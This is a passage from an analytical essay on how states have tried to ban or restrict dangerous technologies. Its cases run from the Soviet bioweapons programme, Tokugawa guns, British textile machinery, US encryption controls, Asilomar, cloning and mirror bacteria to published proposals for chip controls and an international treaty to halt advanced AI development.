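In November 1969 President Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons. At about the same time, the Soviet leadership decided to start a far more ambitious one. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates the decision to between 1969 and 1971. The Soviet Union had worked on such weapons since the 1920s, using germs found in nature. The new programme was to use genetic engineering to make germs more suitable for war. Soviet biology had fallen badly behind, and part of the pressure for the programme came from biologists who saw that the military would pay for the modern methods they wanted to introduce.

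The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and was one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official copies, but it violated the treaty for nearly two decades. *Bioweapons from Russia*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, describes five military facilities and a network of nearly 50 institutes and factories that worked under civilian cover. Many belonged to Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian drug company founded in 1974, which employed more than 30,000 people.

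The state kept this secret partly by limiting what each person knew. Even Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know how the leadership had made its decisions. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious, but the treaty gave them no right to inspect. Fifteen years later, in 1994, a team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson published evidence that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant on the same day.

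The most important disclosures about the Soviet biological weapons programme came from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, fled to Britain in 1989 and revealed that the programme was about ten times larger than Western intelligence had thought. Another senior scientist, Kanatjan Alibekov, confirmed this after he left for the United States in 1992. That year President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had broken the Biological Weapons Convention and said he had ordered it to stop. Russian officials under Vladimir Putin have gone back to denying that it existed.

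CIA officers also disobeyed Nixon, on a much smaller scale, by keeping about eleven grams of shellfish poison that they should have destroyed. A Senate committee exposed them in public hearings in 1975. Openness did not prevent this violation, but it helped to reveal it within about five years and without a defector.

The Soviet case shows that a police state's ability to keep secrets can make its own violations much larger and longer-lasting. The secret police who might have caught a private bioweapon-maker also protected the government's laboratories. The case does not prove that every authoritarian state will cheat, since dozens of them belong to the convention and most have probably never had such a programme.

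### What outsiders can check

In an open state, other countries can learn about an illegal laboratory from newspapers and from workers who talk to members of parliament, as well as from their own inspectors. In a closed state they depend on spies, satellites and the occasional defector. American intelligence on the Soviet biological weapons programme was meagre and often dubious throughout the 1970s, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. The most important sites are still closed to outsiders, and Russia has made it a crime to reveal information about the old programme.

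This secrecy is a problem even if a government has stopped its weapons work. *The Soviet biological weapons program* (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, 2012) says that Mikhail Gorbachev tried to end the work, but that Britain and the United States never obtained clear evidence that he had succeeded. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia Biological Overview* says it is still uncertain how much of the programme was dismantled. If the military laboratories are now harmless, Russia could gain by proving it, but it cannot cite people's silence as evidence when it punishes them for talking.

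A dictator also faces fewer consequences for breaking a promise. Jessica Weeks, who co-wrote the study of personalist regimes, told the magazine writer Preston Schmitt that Kim Jong-un would face no domestic consequences for breaking a promise about nuclear weapons, because nobody in North Korea can criticise him.

Democracies can be secretive about weapons too. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who revealed details of Israel's nuclear programme to a British newspaper in 1986, spent 18 years in prison for it. In the late 1960s the United States ran a deception operation that falsely suggested it had a secret biological weapons programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the operation a "horrendous mistake" because it may have strengthened the Soviet belief that the Americans were still making such weapons after 1969.

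If every country became authoritarian to enforce a ban at home, each government would have less reason to believe the others were complying. A government that suspects a rival of secretly developing a devastating weapon has a strong motive to develop one itself, so worldwide authoritarian rule could make a ban less stable.

### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

Tokugawa Japan is probably the best-known example of a state that turned away from a weapon it knew how to make. Portuguese travellers brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543. Local smiths quickly learned to copy them, and by the end of the century Japanese armies were using guns in very large numbers. Noel Perrin, a professor of English, described how Japan then turned away from guns in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979).

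In Perrin's account, Japan's ruler Toyotomi Hideyoshi began collecting weapons from farmers in 1588. From 1607 Tokugawa Ieyasu, whose family ruled until 1868, concentrated gunmaking in a few places and required smiths to get permission for each order. The government approved few orders except its own, so many smiths turned to other work. After the army put down a rebellion at Shimabara in 1638, guns played little part in Japanese life until American warships arrived in 1853.

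Perrin thought the samurai disliked guns because they let an untrained farmer kill a skilled swordsman. The samurai could act on this dislike because they were numerous and Japan was hard to invade. Perrin had nuclear weapons in mind and wanted to show that people can choose to give up a technology.

Historians of Japan have corrected much of this story. The regional lords kept arsenals, the shogun's rules required them to supply gunners, and schools went on teaching marksmanship. David Howell explains in a 2009 article on firearms in Tokugawa Japan that villagers owned guns too, which the authorities treated as farm tools for driving wild boar and deer from crops. In some areas villagers had more guns than the samurai did. Japan reduced the military use of guns and largely stopped improving them, but it did not give them up.

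Peace may explain this better than the licensing does. The Tokugawa had defeated their last major rivals by 1615, and apart from the Shimabara Rebellion there was almost no large-scale fighting for more than two centuries. Lords who did not expect a war had little reason to pay for better guns. Isolation also helped. In the 1630s the government forbade Japanese people to travel abroad and restricted foreign trade to a few closely supervised channels. No foreign power made a serious attempt to invade, so falling behind Europe in weaponry did not put Japan in immediate danger.

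Both conditions disappeared after 1853. Regional lords bought modern rifles from foreign merchants, and some used them to overthrow the shogun in 1868. Gunmaking knowledge had also survived. In the early nineteenth century, a smith from the gunmaking village of Kunitomo built air guns and reflecting telescopes.

Japan's controls lasted two centuries, so it is fair to count them as a partial success for an authoritarian government. But a democracy can also license a small number of specialist workshops. The measures a democracy could not easily copy, such as the ban on foreign travel, worked only because powerful countries left Japan alone. To achieve the same today, a state would have to keep out foreign knowledge as well as foreign weapons, and hope that no rival used the technology against it.

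### Speed and continuity

An authoritarian government can move faster than a democratic one because it does not have to win a vote or defend a lawsuit. In the spring of 2021, China ordered an end to bitcoin mining, which takes warehouses full of specialised computers. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, China's share of the world's mining fell from almost half in April to zero in July, then rose back above 20 per cent by September. Some miners had probably kept operating throughout and hidden their location. The government closed large, obvious sites in weeks, which few democracies could have done. But it did not stop smaller operators, even though their machines use a lot of electricity.

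Fewer legal limits can also allow earlier action. Japanese police were slow to investigate the cult Aum Shinrikyo in the early 1990s, partly because they were wary of interfering with a religious organisation. China's government would probably not have hesitated. But it can also miss violations of its own rules. In November 2018 the American magazine *MIT Technology Review* revealed that a scientist in Shenzhen, He Jiankui, was trying to create gene-edited babies, which Chinese rules did not allow. Its reporter had found documents in a public Chinese register. A court sentenced He to three years in prison, but this came too late to prevent the experiment, because twin girls had already been born when the magazine published its report.

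Continuity is a more doubtful advantage. A newly elected government may abandon its predecessor's policy, as the Trump administration did when it withdrew the United States from the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018. A stable ruling party avoids this risk and can keep a policy for decades, but a personalist dictator can drop one overnight, and nobody can make him keep it.

### The errors of a surveillance state

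China has more surveillance equipment than any other country, so it gives some idea of how well authoritarian monitoring works in practice. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue that such monitoring cannot avoid a trade-off between missing threats and raising false alarms, which anger innocent people. They call this the calibration dilemma.

A democracy would face the same trade-off, but Anastasopoulos and Lian think dictatorships find it harder because their information is worse. Local officials want to look competent, so they may hide incidents when the leadership demands stability and exaggerate threats when it demands vigilance. Companies that sell surveillance systems overstate how reliable they are. Citizens learn to avoid words and routes that attract attention. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues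 about what turned out to be Covid-19. A government that punishes such warnings may learn of a dangerous experiment later than one that tolerates them.

Anastasopoulos and Lian's main example is the health code, a phone app that Chinese authorities used during the pandemic to classify people as green, yellow or red. A red code could confine someone to their home, often with no clear explanation and no workable way to appeal. In 2022 officials in Henan province reportedly turned codes red to stop people from travelling to protest against banks that had frozen their savings. Protests against the Covid restrictions spread across the country in November, and on 7 December the government abruptly lifted many of them. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this pattern of tightening and sudden loosening "threshold whiplash". It would be dangerous in a ban that has to be enforced without interruption.

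They go too far when they argue that better AI can only move the problem around, because a more accurate system can reduce both kinds of error. The economy was also a major reason for the end of the Covid restrictions, so the reversal is not clear evidence about classification errors. They accept that AI is good at some tasks, such as finding a known suspect in a controlled place or filtering predictable content. A government with a list of trained virologists might make good use of this.

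Most of their evidence also concerns political dissent rather than weapon-making. Protesters in November 2022 held up blank sheets of paper, which suppliers would have no reason to report anyone for buying, whereas someone building a weapon usually needs equipment and materials that leave traces. Ordinary citizens also have good reason to report a neighbour who is growing a deadly virus, but many would protect a neighbour who criticises the government.

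Any police force gets some of its best information from people who are willing to help, and a government can lose that help by using the same powers against its critics. A laboratory technician who remembers the red codes in Henan may notice a colleague doing something strange and decide that it is safer to say nothing.

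## Controls attempted in open societies: machinery, encryption and biotechnology

Governments without mass surveillance have also tried to keep useful technologies from spreading, including textile machines, encryption and genetic engineering. None of these depended on a scarce material like plutonium that governments could guard, and many people had ordinary uses for them. This makes them closer to general-purpose technologies than the bomb is, though only encryption has become ubiquitous.

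### Britain's spinning machines

In the eighteenth century Britain had the world's best textile machinery and tried to keep it from other countries. *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* (Jeremy, 1973) counts ten major laws that Parliament passed between 1695 and 1799 against exporting machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. An act of 1749 made it a crime to entice any manufacturing worker abroad, and in 1774 Parliament banned the export of tools for making cotton cloth. An Irish law of 1785 set a £500 fine and twelve months in prison for recruiting a textile worker to emigrate.

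Britain had a parliament but was not a democracy, since only about 3 per cent of the population could vote. Very few of the workers whose emigration these laws restricted were among them. Under an act of 1718, an artisan who stayed abroad for six months after an official warning could lose his property in Britain and his rights as a subject. Adam Smith complained in *The Wealth of Nations* that such laws sacrificed "the boasted liberty of the subject" to the interests of merchants and manufacturers.

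The best-known person to defy the ban was Samuel Slater, who had served an apprenticeship in Derbyshire with a partner of Richard Arkwright, the inventor of a water-powered spinning machine. In 1788 Pennsylvania awarded £100 to John Hague, a textile machine builder. Slater read about the award in a newspaper, decided to emigrate and sailed the next year. He reportedly carried no drawings, so a customs officer would have found nothing to seize. By the end of 1790 he had machines of Arkwright's type spinning cotton in Rhode Island.

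At first the ban on emigration mattered more than the ban on exports, because a machine was little use without somebody who understood it. An advanced machine called the spinning mule reached Philadelphia in 1783, but the mechanic who tried to assemble it failed. Copying became easier as more people learned to build machines. In 1794 an English clothmaker visited an American factory and found that workers had made all its machinery on the spot from British models, as Frank Garmon recounts. By 1824 some London engineers told a parliamentary committee that the French needed only drawings from an encyclopaedia to build a machine. Manchester manufacturers, who had more experience of textile machinery, insisted that foreigners still needed a full-size machine to copy.

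Foreign governments and employers tried to get around the laws. ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer* describes how John Holker, an exile from the Manchester area, recruited English workmen for the French government. French agents visited English workshops at mealtimes and offered high wages. Once workers accepted, the French could use contracts, debts and a passport system to coerce them into staying with their new employers. Smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major British ports and could buy insurance against discovery, according to *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog summary of Jeremy's research.

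Parliament lifted the emigration ban in 1824 and the last controls on exporting machinery in 1843. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) found that the policy had become increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce. British mill owners wanted to keep machines from foreign competitors, while machine-makers wanted to sell to them.

The bans may have delayed American manufacturers. Arkwright patented his machine in 1769, and Slater first had copies running in America twenty-one years later. But war, a shortage of capital and cheap British cloth also held American manufacturers back, so the bans caused at most part of the delay.

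### Encryption in the United States

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the twentieth century, governments had nearly all the expertise. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a method that let people communicate securely without having met to agree on a secret key. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) describes the long dispute that followed. Americans could use any encryption they liked at home, but until 1996 the government classified it as a munition and required a licence to export it. The government usually limited exported software to 40-bit keys.

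A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles that number. In January 1997 a graduate student in California borrowed about 250 university computers, tested roughly 100 billion keys an hour and found the right one in three and a half hours. Testing every 56-bit key at that speed would have taken 82 years, but in 1998 campaigners built a machine for under $250,000 that found one in less than three days. A fixed limit on key length therefore made exported software less secure every year, just as companies were starting to use it for banking and shopping.

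The export rules affected Americans at home as well, because many companies sold a single weak version everywhere to avoid making two.

In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise called the Clipper chip, a government-designed chip with strong encryption that would be built into telephones and later computers. Under an arrangement known as key escrow, federal agencies would hold a copy of each key and release it to the police if a court ordered them to. Use of the chip was voluntary, but according to Jarvis and Martin's *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, the FBI had argued in a classified 1992 report for prohibiting encryption that the authorities could not read.

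The administration also had to deal with software that anyone could copy. In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann had released PGP, a free program that gave ordinary people strong encryption, and it soon spread abroad. The customs service opened a criminal investigation in 1993, and prosecutors dropped it in 1996 without giving a reason. Zimmermann told the Senate that year that bad people sometimes win elections, and that if they inherited a system for watching everybody who opposed them, theirs could be "the last government we ever elect".

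Daniel Bernstein challenged the export rules in court. The government allowed people to export hash functions, which check whether a file has changed, so he wrote a short program that turned a hash function into an encryption system. He then tried for several years to get permission to publish it, without success. In 1996 Judge Marilyn Patel ruled that computer source code is speech and that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional restraint on it. When President Clinton moved civilian encryption to a different set of export rules, she ruled against those too. But a judge in Washington dismissed a case brought by the engineer Phil Karn, who wanted to export a disk containing code from a book that was already on sale overseas.

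### Who defeated the encryption controls

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan credit court rulings and executive action with rolling back the restrictions. Jarvis and Martin concluded that the government gave up key escrow mainly because of industry pressure. Microsoft and other companies argued that foreign customers would not buy products that the American government could unlock. Those customers could easily go elsewhere, since a trade association had counted 143 foreign encryption products on the market in 1993, against 133 American ones. In 1997 the European Commission rejected key escrow, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse it. Without foreign agreement, escrow would only have handicapped American companies.

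The evidence for this comes largely from interviews with eleven of the 55 people Jarvis and Martin approached. Most of the eleven named industry as the strongest influence. Bruce McConnell, who had co-chaired the White House's committee on encryption, recalled that its policy papers never mentioned the court cases as relevant. Richard George of the National Security Agency (NSA) disagreed and said the rulings were the main influence. Stewart Baker, the agency's former chief lawyer, thought privacy groups could not have won without industry, and added that "nobody looked too closely" at whether escrow would have ruined foreign sales.

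The courts may have had more effect on the export rules than on key escrow, which ended earlier. In May 1999 an appeals panel upheld Patel's ruling. In September the White House announced it would drop nearly all limits on exporting retail encryption, and the new rules took effect in January 2000. The timing does not prove that the judges caused the change, because Congress was considering similar bills and companies were still lobbying.

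The controls lasted about a quarter of a century after Diffie and Hellman's paper. Among other limits on liberty, scientists needed a licence before publishing code, and one man was under criminal investigation for three years for releasing free software. The controls also left security weaknesses. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites and browsers into using the weak encryption of the 1990s.

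The government still wanted to read people's messages after it lost the public argument. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described a secret NSA effort, begun around 2000, to break common encryption and insert weaknesses into commercial products. Jarvis and Martin suggest that the agency may have invested more in covert methods because it had lost the open debate. If so, defeating a control that at least required a court order led to one the public could not examine.

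### The Asilomar rules

Biologists restricted themselves before any government asked them to. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried about accidentally creating a dangerous microbe, perhaps by putting genes from a tumour virus into bacteria that can live in the human gut. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other American scientists publicly asked colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments.

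The pause lasted seven months. About 150 people, mostly scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most work under precautions that increased with the estimated risk, including sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. They also agreed to put off some experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the recommendations into rules for the research it funded.

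The main penalty for breaking the rules was loss of funding. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried an unapproved recombinant DNA treatment on patients abroad, and the NIH withdrew some of his grants. Companies did not have to follow the rules, but most did. The NIH began to relax the rules in the late 1970s, as researchers gained experience and did not find the dangers they had feared. By 1982 a company was selling human insulin made by engineered bacteria.

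Asilomar showed that scientists would accept a short delay followed by permission, which is weaker evidence of self-restraint than its admirers often claim. Anyone who kept the pause could expect to return to the work soon with the same funding. Laws played little part, so the loss of liberty was small, but the scientists were also setting the rules for their own field. They deliberately left biological weapons and wider ethical questions off the agenda. Soviet scientists attended while their government was secretly planning to use the new techniques in weapons.

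### Cloning and gene-edited babies

In 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Many countries moved quickly to prevent human cloning. In 2001 Britain made implanting a cloned human embryo punishable by up to ten years in prison, and in 2004 France made reproductive cloning punishable by thirty years. The UN General Assembly passed a non-binding declaration against human cloning in 2005. Almost thirty years after Dolly, there is no confirmed case of a cloned baby.

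The bans may be only part of the reason that nobody is known to have cloned a baby. Nobody is known to have done so in the United States either, where Congress never passed a federal criminal ban because it could not agree on whether to forbid cloning embryos for research too. The drug regulator says that anyone trying to clone a baby would need its permission. Cloning is also unreliable. Dolly was the only success from 277 attempts, and the Chinese team that cloned two monkeys in 2018 implanted 79 embryos to get them. Few parents would accept those odds when there are better ways to have a child. Cloning has become a business where customers exist, and an American company will clone a dog for about $50,000.

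Gene editing is more tempting because it might prevent disease or eventually give a child advantages. He Jiankui's experiment in Shenzhen broke Chinese guidelines, but no criminal law specifically covered gene-edited babies. In December 2019 a court instead convicted him of practising medicine illegally, sentenced him to prison, fined him 3 million yuan and punished two colleagues. By then a third edited child had been born. In 2021 China made implanting an edited or cloned human embryo a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison.

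Almost all leading scientists in the field condemned the experiment. But several American scientists had known about He's plans, and although some had urged him to stop, none had told the public. Bill Joy hoped that scientists would report colleagues who did forbidden work, but in this case no one reported He's work in time.

Since 2015, the US Congress has used a clause in the budget to prevent the drug regulator from considering any application to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. The clause expires with each budget, so the ban would end if Congress did nothing, but Congress has repeatedly renewed it through several changes of government.

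Few couples at risk of passing on a serious disease need gene editing, because they can usually test several embryos and choose a healthy one. But commercial interest may be growing. In 2025 an American start-up called Preventive raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe. Success would remove the most widely shared objection to the procedure, which is that it is unsafe.

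### Mirror-image bacteria

Like gloves, the molecules of life can be left- or right-handed. Proteins use left-handed building blocks and DNA uses right-handed sugars. A mirror-image bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems might not recognise it, and the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it. It could therefore spread through the environment and kill people, animals and crops.

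In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should make mirror bacteria unless new evidence showed them to be safe. *Danger in the mirror*, in The Biologist, reports that some of these scientists had previously worked towards making them. In *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025) argue that this is an unusually good opportunity for a ban because the bacteria do not exist, they know of nobody trying to make them, and the bacteria would have little use. Individual mirror molecules may make good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can already make those molecules without bacteria.

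Restraint on creating mirror life has so far depended mainly on funding. Cuéllar and colleagues estimate that the work would take ten years or more, but that an investment of $500 million to $1 billion could shorten this. Few private groups have that much to spend. Public agencies in the United States, China and Europe supported early research in the field, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), so most of the likely money would disappear if a small number of funders refused to support it. But the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* warns that progress in making mirror components could lower the cost and allow more people to try.

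Support for a ban grew in 2026. In July the British government published commitments to work on the risks of mirror life, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association joined the American Nuclear Threat Initiative in declaring that such organisms "should never be created" (both in GCBR Organization Updates, 2026). *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, RAND Corporation, 2026) advises the United States to involve China early and to renounce mirror life even if it suspects others of pursuing it. Kalra and colleagues also expect that some scientists may go ahead anyway, because they doubt the danger or think they can control it. In November, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein and RAND colleagues, 2026) put the creation of mirror life perhaps ten to thirty years away. The restraint still rests on declarations and funding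 decisions, so it has restricted liberty very little.

The hard part is deciding which steps toward a mirror bacterium to forbid. A mirror-image version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, would be useful for making drugs but would also bring a mirror bacterium closer. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), one speaker suggested it as a possible red line, while another thought it premature to choose measures for reducing the risk. The chemist David Perrin doubts the danger itself. In BBC Science Focus's *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, he says that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies and that several common antibiotics should work on mirror cells. If laboratories begin to sell drugs made with mirror ribosomes, more scientists and companies will have a reason to agree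 with him.

### A private weapons programme in Japan

Professional norms do little to restrain people who have left their profession for a cult. Aum Shinrikyo recruited science graduates, had legal status as a religious organisation and developed chemical weapons in Japan, which had a free press and a low crime rate.

The police had several warnings. In November 1989 a lawyer preparing a case against the cult disappeared with his wife and baby son, and relatives found an Aum badge in their home. In June 1994 the nerve agent sarin killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto. Investigators concentrated on a local man who had reported the attack and whose wife was badly injured in it. That autumn police scientists found traces linked to sarin in soil near an Aum compound, and a national newspaper reported this on 1 January 1995. The police planned a large raid for 22 March, but two days earlier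 cult members released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing at least 13 people and injuring thousands.

The police did not need mass surveillance to find Aum, although the case is sometimes used to argue for it. They had a suspect organisation, an address and physical evidence. They were slow because they were wary of interfering with a religion, separate regional forces handled different parts of the case, and Japanese law did not specifically forbid making sarin. Parliament banned it within a month of the subway attack.

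Japan's later response was restrained. In 1997 an independent commission refused to dissolve Aum under a law against subversive groups because it no longer seemed an immediate danger. A 1999 law instead lets officials inspect the group's premises for periods of up to three years, and the authorities have kept renewing this power for its successor organisations. The surveillance has lasted more than 25 years, but it covers few people and officials have to justify each extension.

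### Demand and professional agreement

Leaving aside Aum, which was a failure of policing, the attempts at control follow a fairly clear pattern.

| Technology | Demand | View of most specialists | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| British textile machinery | Strong abroad | Divided | The bans failed |
| Strong encryption | Strong | Against controls | The government gave way |
| Recombinant DNA | Strong once companies saw products | For a pause, then for rules | A short pause, then rapid growth |
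| Human reproductive cloning | Weak | Against the technology | No confirmed births |
| Gene-edited babies | Weak so far | Against it for now | Three known births |
| Mirror bacteria | Weak | Against the technology | None exist |

Bans held where few people wanted the product and specialists agreed that nobody should make it. A government then needs little coercion, because the people able to break the rule mostly support it and would gain little by breaking it. Strong demand gives people a reason to emigrate, smuggle, lobby and sue, and gives other countries a reason to supply the banned product.

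Weak demand for gene-edited children did not stop He Jiankui, who seems to have wanted scientific fame more than customers. One person with an unusual motive can break a ban that nearly everyone supports. The birth of three edited children was not a catastrophe, but the creation of a single mirror bacterium might be, so a standard of compliance that is good enough for human gene editing could be useless for mirror bacteria.

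Strong demand does not always defeat a ban. Refrigerators and aerosol cans once depended on chemicals called CFCs, which damage the ozone layer. Under a treaty signed in 1987, countries phased out nearly all production, although the industry was large and profitable. Manufacturers could keep food cold and spray cans working with other chemicals, and scientists could detect cheating by sampling the air. In 2018 scientists reported unexpected emissions of one banned CFC. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions then fell. Demand therefore threatens a ban mainly when no permitted substitute can satisfy it. Embryo testing can replace most gene editing, and chemical synthesis can replace mirror bacteria.

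A more serious problem is that the successes and failures differ in more than demand. Spinning machines did not threaten civilisation, and few people outside law enforcement and intelligence were convinced that encryption was dangerous. Most people think cloning babies is wrong, and cloning is also difficult. The bans that held may have held because they seemed justified or because the work was hard, and half a dozen cases are too few to tell these explanations apart.

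The choice of cases is also biased. Slater and Zimmermann became famous because they succeeded, while a craftsman whom customs officers turned back at Liverpool or a scientist who quietly dropped a dangerous project left little trace. This makes bans look weaker than they are. But people also credit bans with preventing things that hardly anybody tried to make, which makes bans look stronger.

Even a perfect record is weak evidence that a ban will last indefinitely. If the chance of a first cloned baby were 2.3 per cent every year, there would be about a 50 per cent chance of thirty years without one, but a 69 per cent chance of one within the next fifty years. The true chance may be far lower, but the record alone is not enough to establish that.

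There is least historical evidence about the technologies that would be hardest for a democracy to control: those that millions of customers want, that have no good substitute, and that specialists believe could kill on a vast scale.

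## Proposals to stop the independent development of advanced AI

Huge numbers of people use advanced AI, few other tools do the same work, and many of its developers think it could cause a catastrophe. No government has banned its development, but researchers have published detailed plans for restricting it. Some of these plans would restrict only terrorists and small hostile states, while others would stop everyone, including the leading companies.

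### Keeping AI from terrorists

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is the best-known plan of the narrower kind. It proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that names the buyer, and owners would report every resale or move. Officials would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there, and would supervise the disposal of broken chips so that nobody could secretly resell them. Chips could also estimate their own location by timing signals from several known points. These estimates are accurate to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country. A chip in the wrong country could then switch itself off. Hendrycks and colleagues expect such features to reduce smuggling but not end it.

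They also want better protection for model weights, but only enough to stop terrorists and disloyal employees. Keeping out Chinese spies would be much harder. They write that at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals, and that expelling them would send valuable people abroad. They would relax the laws that limit background checks on job applicants, and have the government and companies share information about staff fired as security risks. Being identified as a risk in this way could end someone's career, so a democracy would need to provide a right of appeal.

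Finally, companies would train their models to refuse dangerous requests and check the identity of customers who need help with sensitive subjects such as virology. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer legal liability to licensing here, because the best safeguards change every year. They also propose an international ban on releasing the weights of any model that matches an expert virologist.

A democracy could do nearly all of this with export licences, inspections and lawsuits. But only the chip tracking makes it harder for a group to train its own model, and only while training takes many chips.

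Hendrycks and colleagues rely on threats to restrain other governments, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one country raced to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly every mental task, its rivals would sabotage the project by hacking it or, as a last resort, bombing its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think a voluntary moratorium would fail because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid and nobody could verify compliance. They do not intend the standoff to last for decades, so this is not a plan to prevent superintelligence indefinitely. It also depends on covert attacks like Stuxnet, which voters cannot judge beforehand.

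### A treaty to stop everyone

A much more ambitious plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that has long warned that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would stop general-purpose AI from advancing but let people keep using existing models. The United States and China would lead it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the ban elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

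The treaty would limit the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations would be illegal, training with between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval, and training with fewer than 10<sup>22</sup> would be unrestricted. Some developers already exceed the upper limit. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Nobody can recall existing models whose weights are public, but the treaty would limit further training of them to 10<sup>23</sup> operations.

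Within 120 days, members would have to move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared facilities that inspectors could monitor. The H100 is a widely used AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few private individuals would be affected. The number 16 follows from the limits on training. At an optimistic but realistic speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.58 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second, so reaching the lower limit would take

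10<sup>22</sup> / (1.58 × 10<sup>16</sup>) ≈ 633,000 seconds, or about 7.3 days

Reaching the upper limit would take two years.

Anyone who wanted to train a model between the two limits would have to show inspectors the code and data and use only techniques on an approved list. Training could start only after an American and a Chinese inspector at the site had agreed in writing. A university in either country would therefore need permission from the other country's inspector to train a medium-sized model. This requirement is a good safeguard against cheating, but it would be hard to get through the US Senate.

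The United States and China would initially make up the treaty's Executive Council, and each would have a veto. They could amend the treaty for all members, while other countries, such as India or Brazil, could only make recommendations. The Council could also order an inspection of a suspicious site at 24 hours' notice, but only by consensus, so as drafted, either superpower could apparently block an inspection of itself. Scher and colleagues expect both to also rely heavily on their own intelligence services.

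Countries outside the treaty would normally be unable to buy AI chips or the machines that make them, though they could rent monitored chips in member countries. A member could leave with twelve months' notice, but would first have to hand over or disable its large clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice and has no such condition.

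If a country seemed to be building superintelligence, whether or not it had joined the treaty, others could take "Protective Actions" against it. They would normally begin with sanctions, but could go on to sabotage, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes. They would have to publish their reasons and stop once the danger was over. The treaty presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors would therefore not have to prove intent, but the presumption would also apply to a company that exceeded the limits to train a model for translating documents.

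The treaty has no expiry date, and Scher and colleagues think it might have to last for decades. They suggest lifting it once researchers have a track record, over several years, of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend). Experts would also have to agree that the methods would work on superintelligence, and governments would need strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored development project. The treaty counts as indefinite prevention, even though Scher and colleagues hope it will end. Because the Council decides by consensus, either superpower could keep the ban in place even if the other thought the conditions had been met.

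### Why controlling chips would not be enough

Scher and colleagues would ban research as well as large-scale training. They admit that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they think a limit on chips would soon become useless without it. They assume that better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability by two-thirds every year. To keep that capability out of reach, inspectors would have to lower the 16-chip limit to about five after one year and two after two years, and after three years even a single chip would be over the limit.

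If the limits stayed where they were, a model that first took 10<sup>24</sup> operations would take only 10<sup>22</sup> after

log 100 / log 3 ≈ 4.2 years

and anyone could then train it without telling the inspectors. At the sixfold yearly rate that Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated, this would take about 2.6 years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold, which is worth nearly two years of ordinary progress. A completely different approach to AI might need few specialised chips at all.

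The ban would cover research into better general training methods, more efficient AI chips, new ways of making those chips, and anything that would undermine the inspections. Members would also have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited work. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. Each country would set its own penalties. In a footnote, Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

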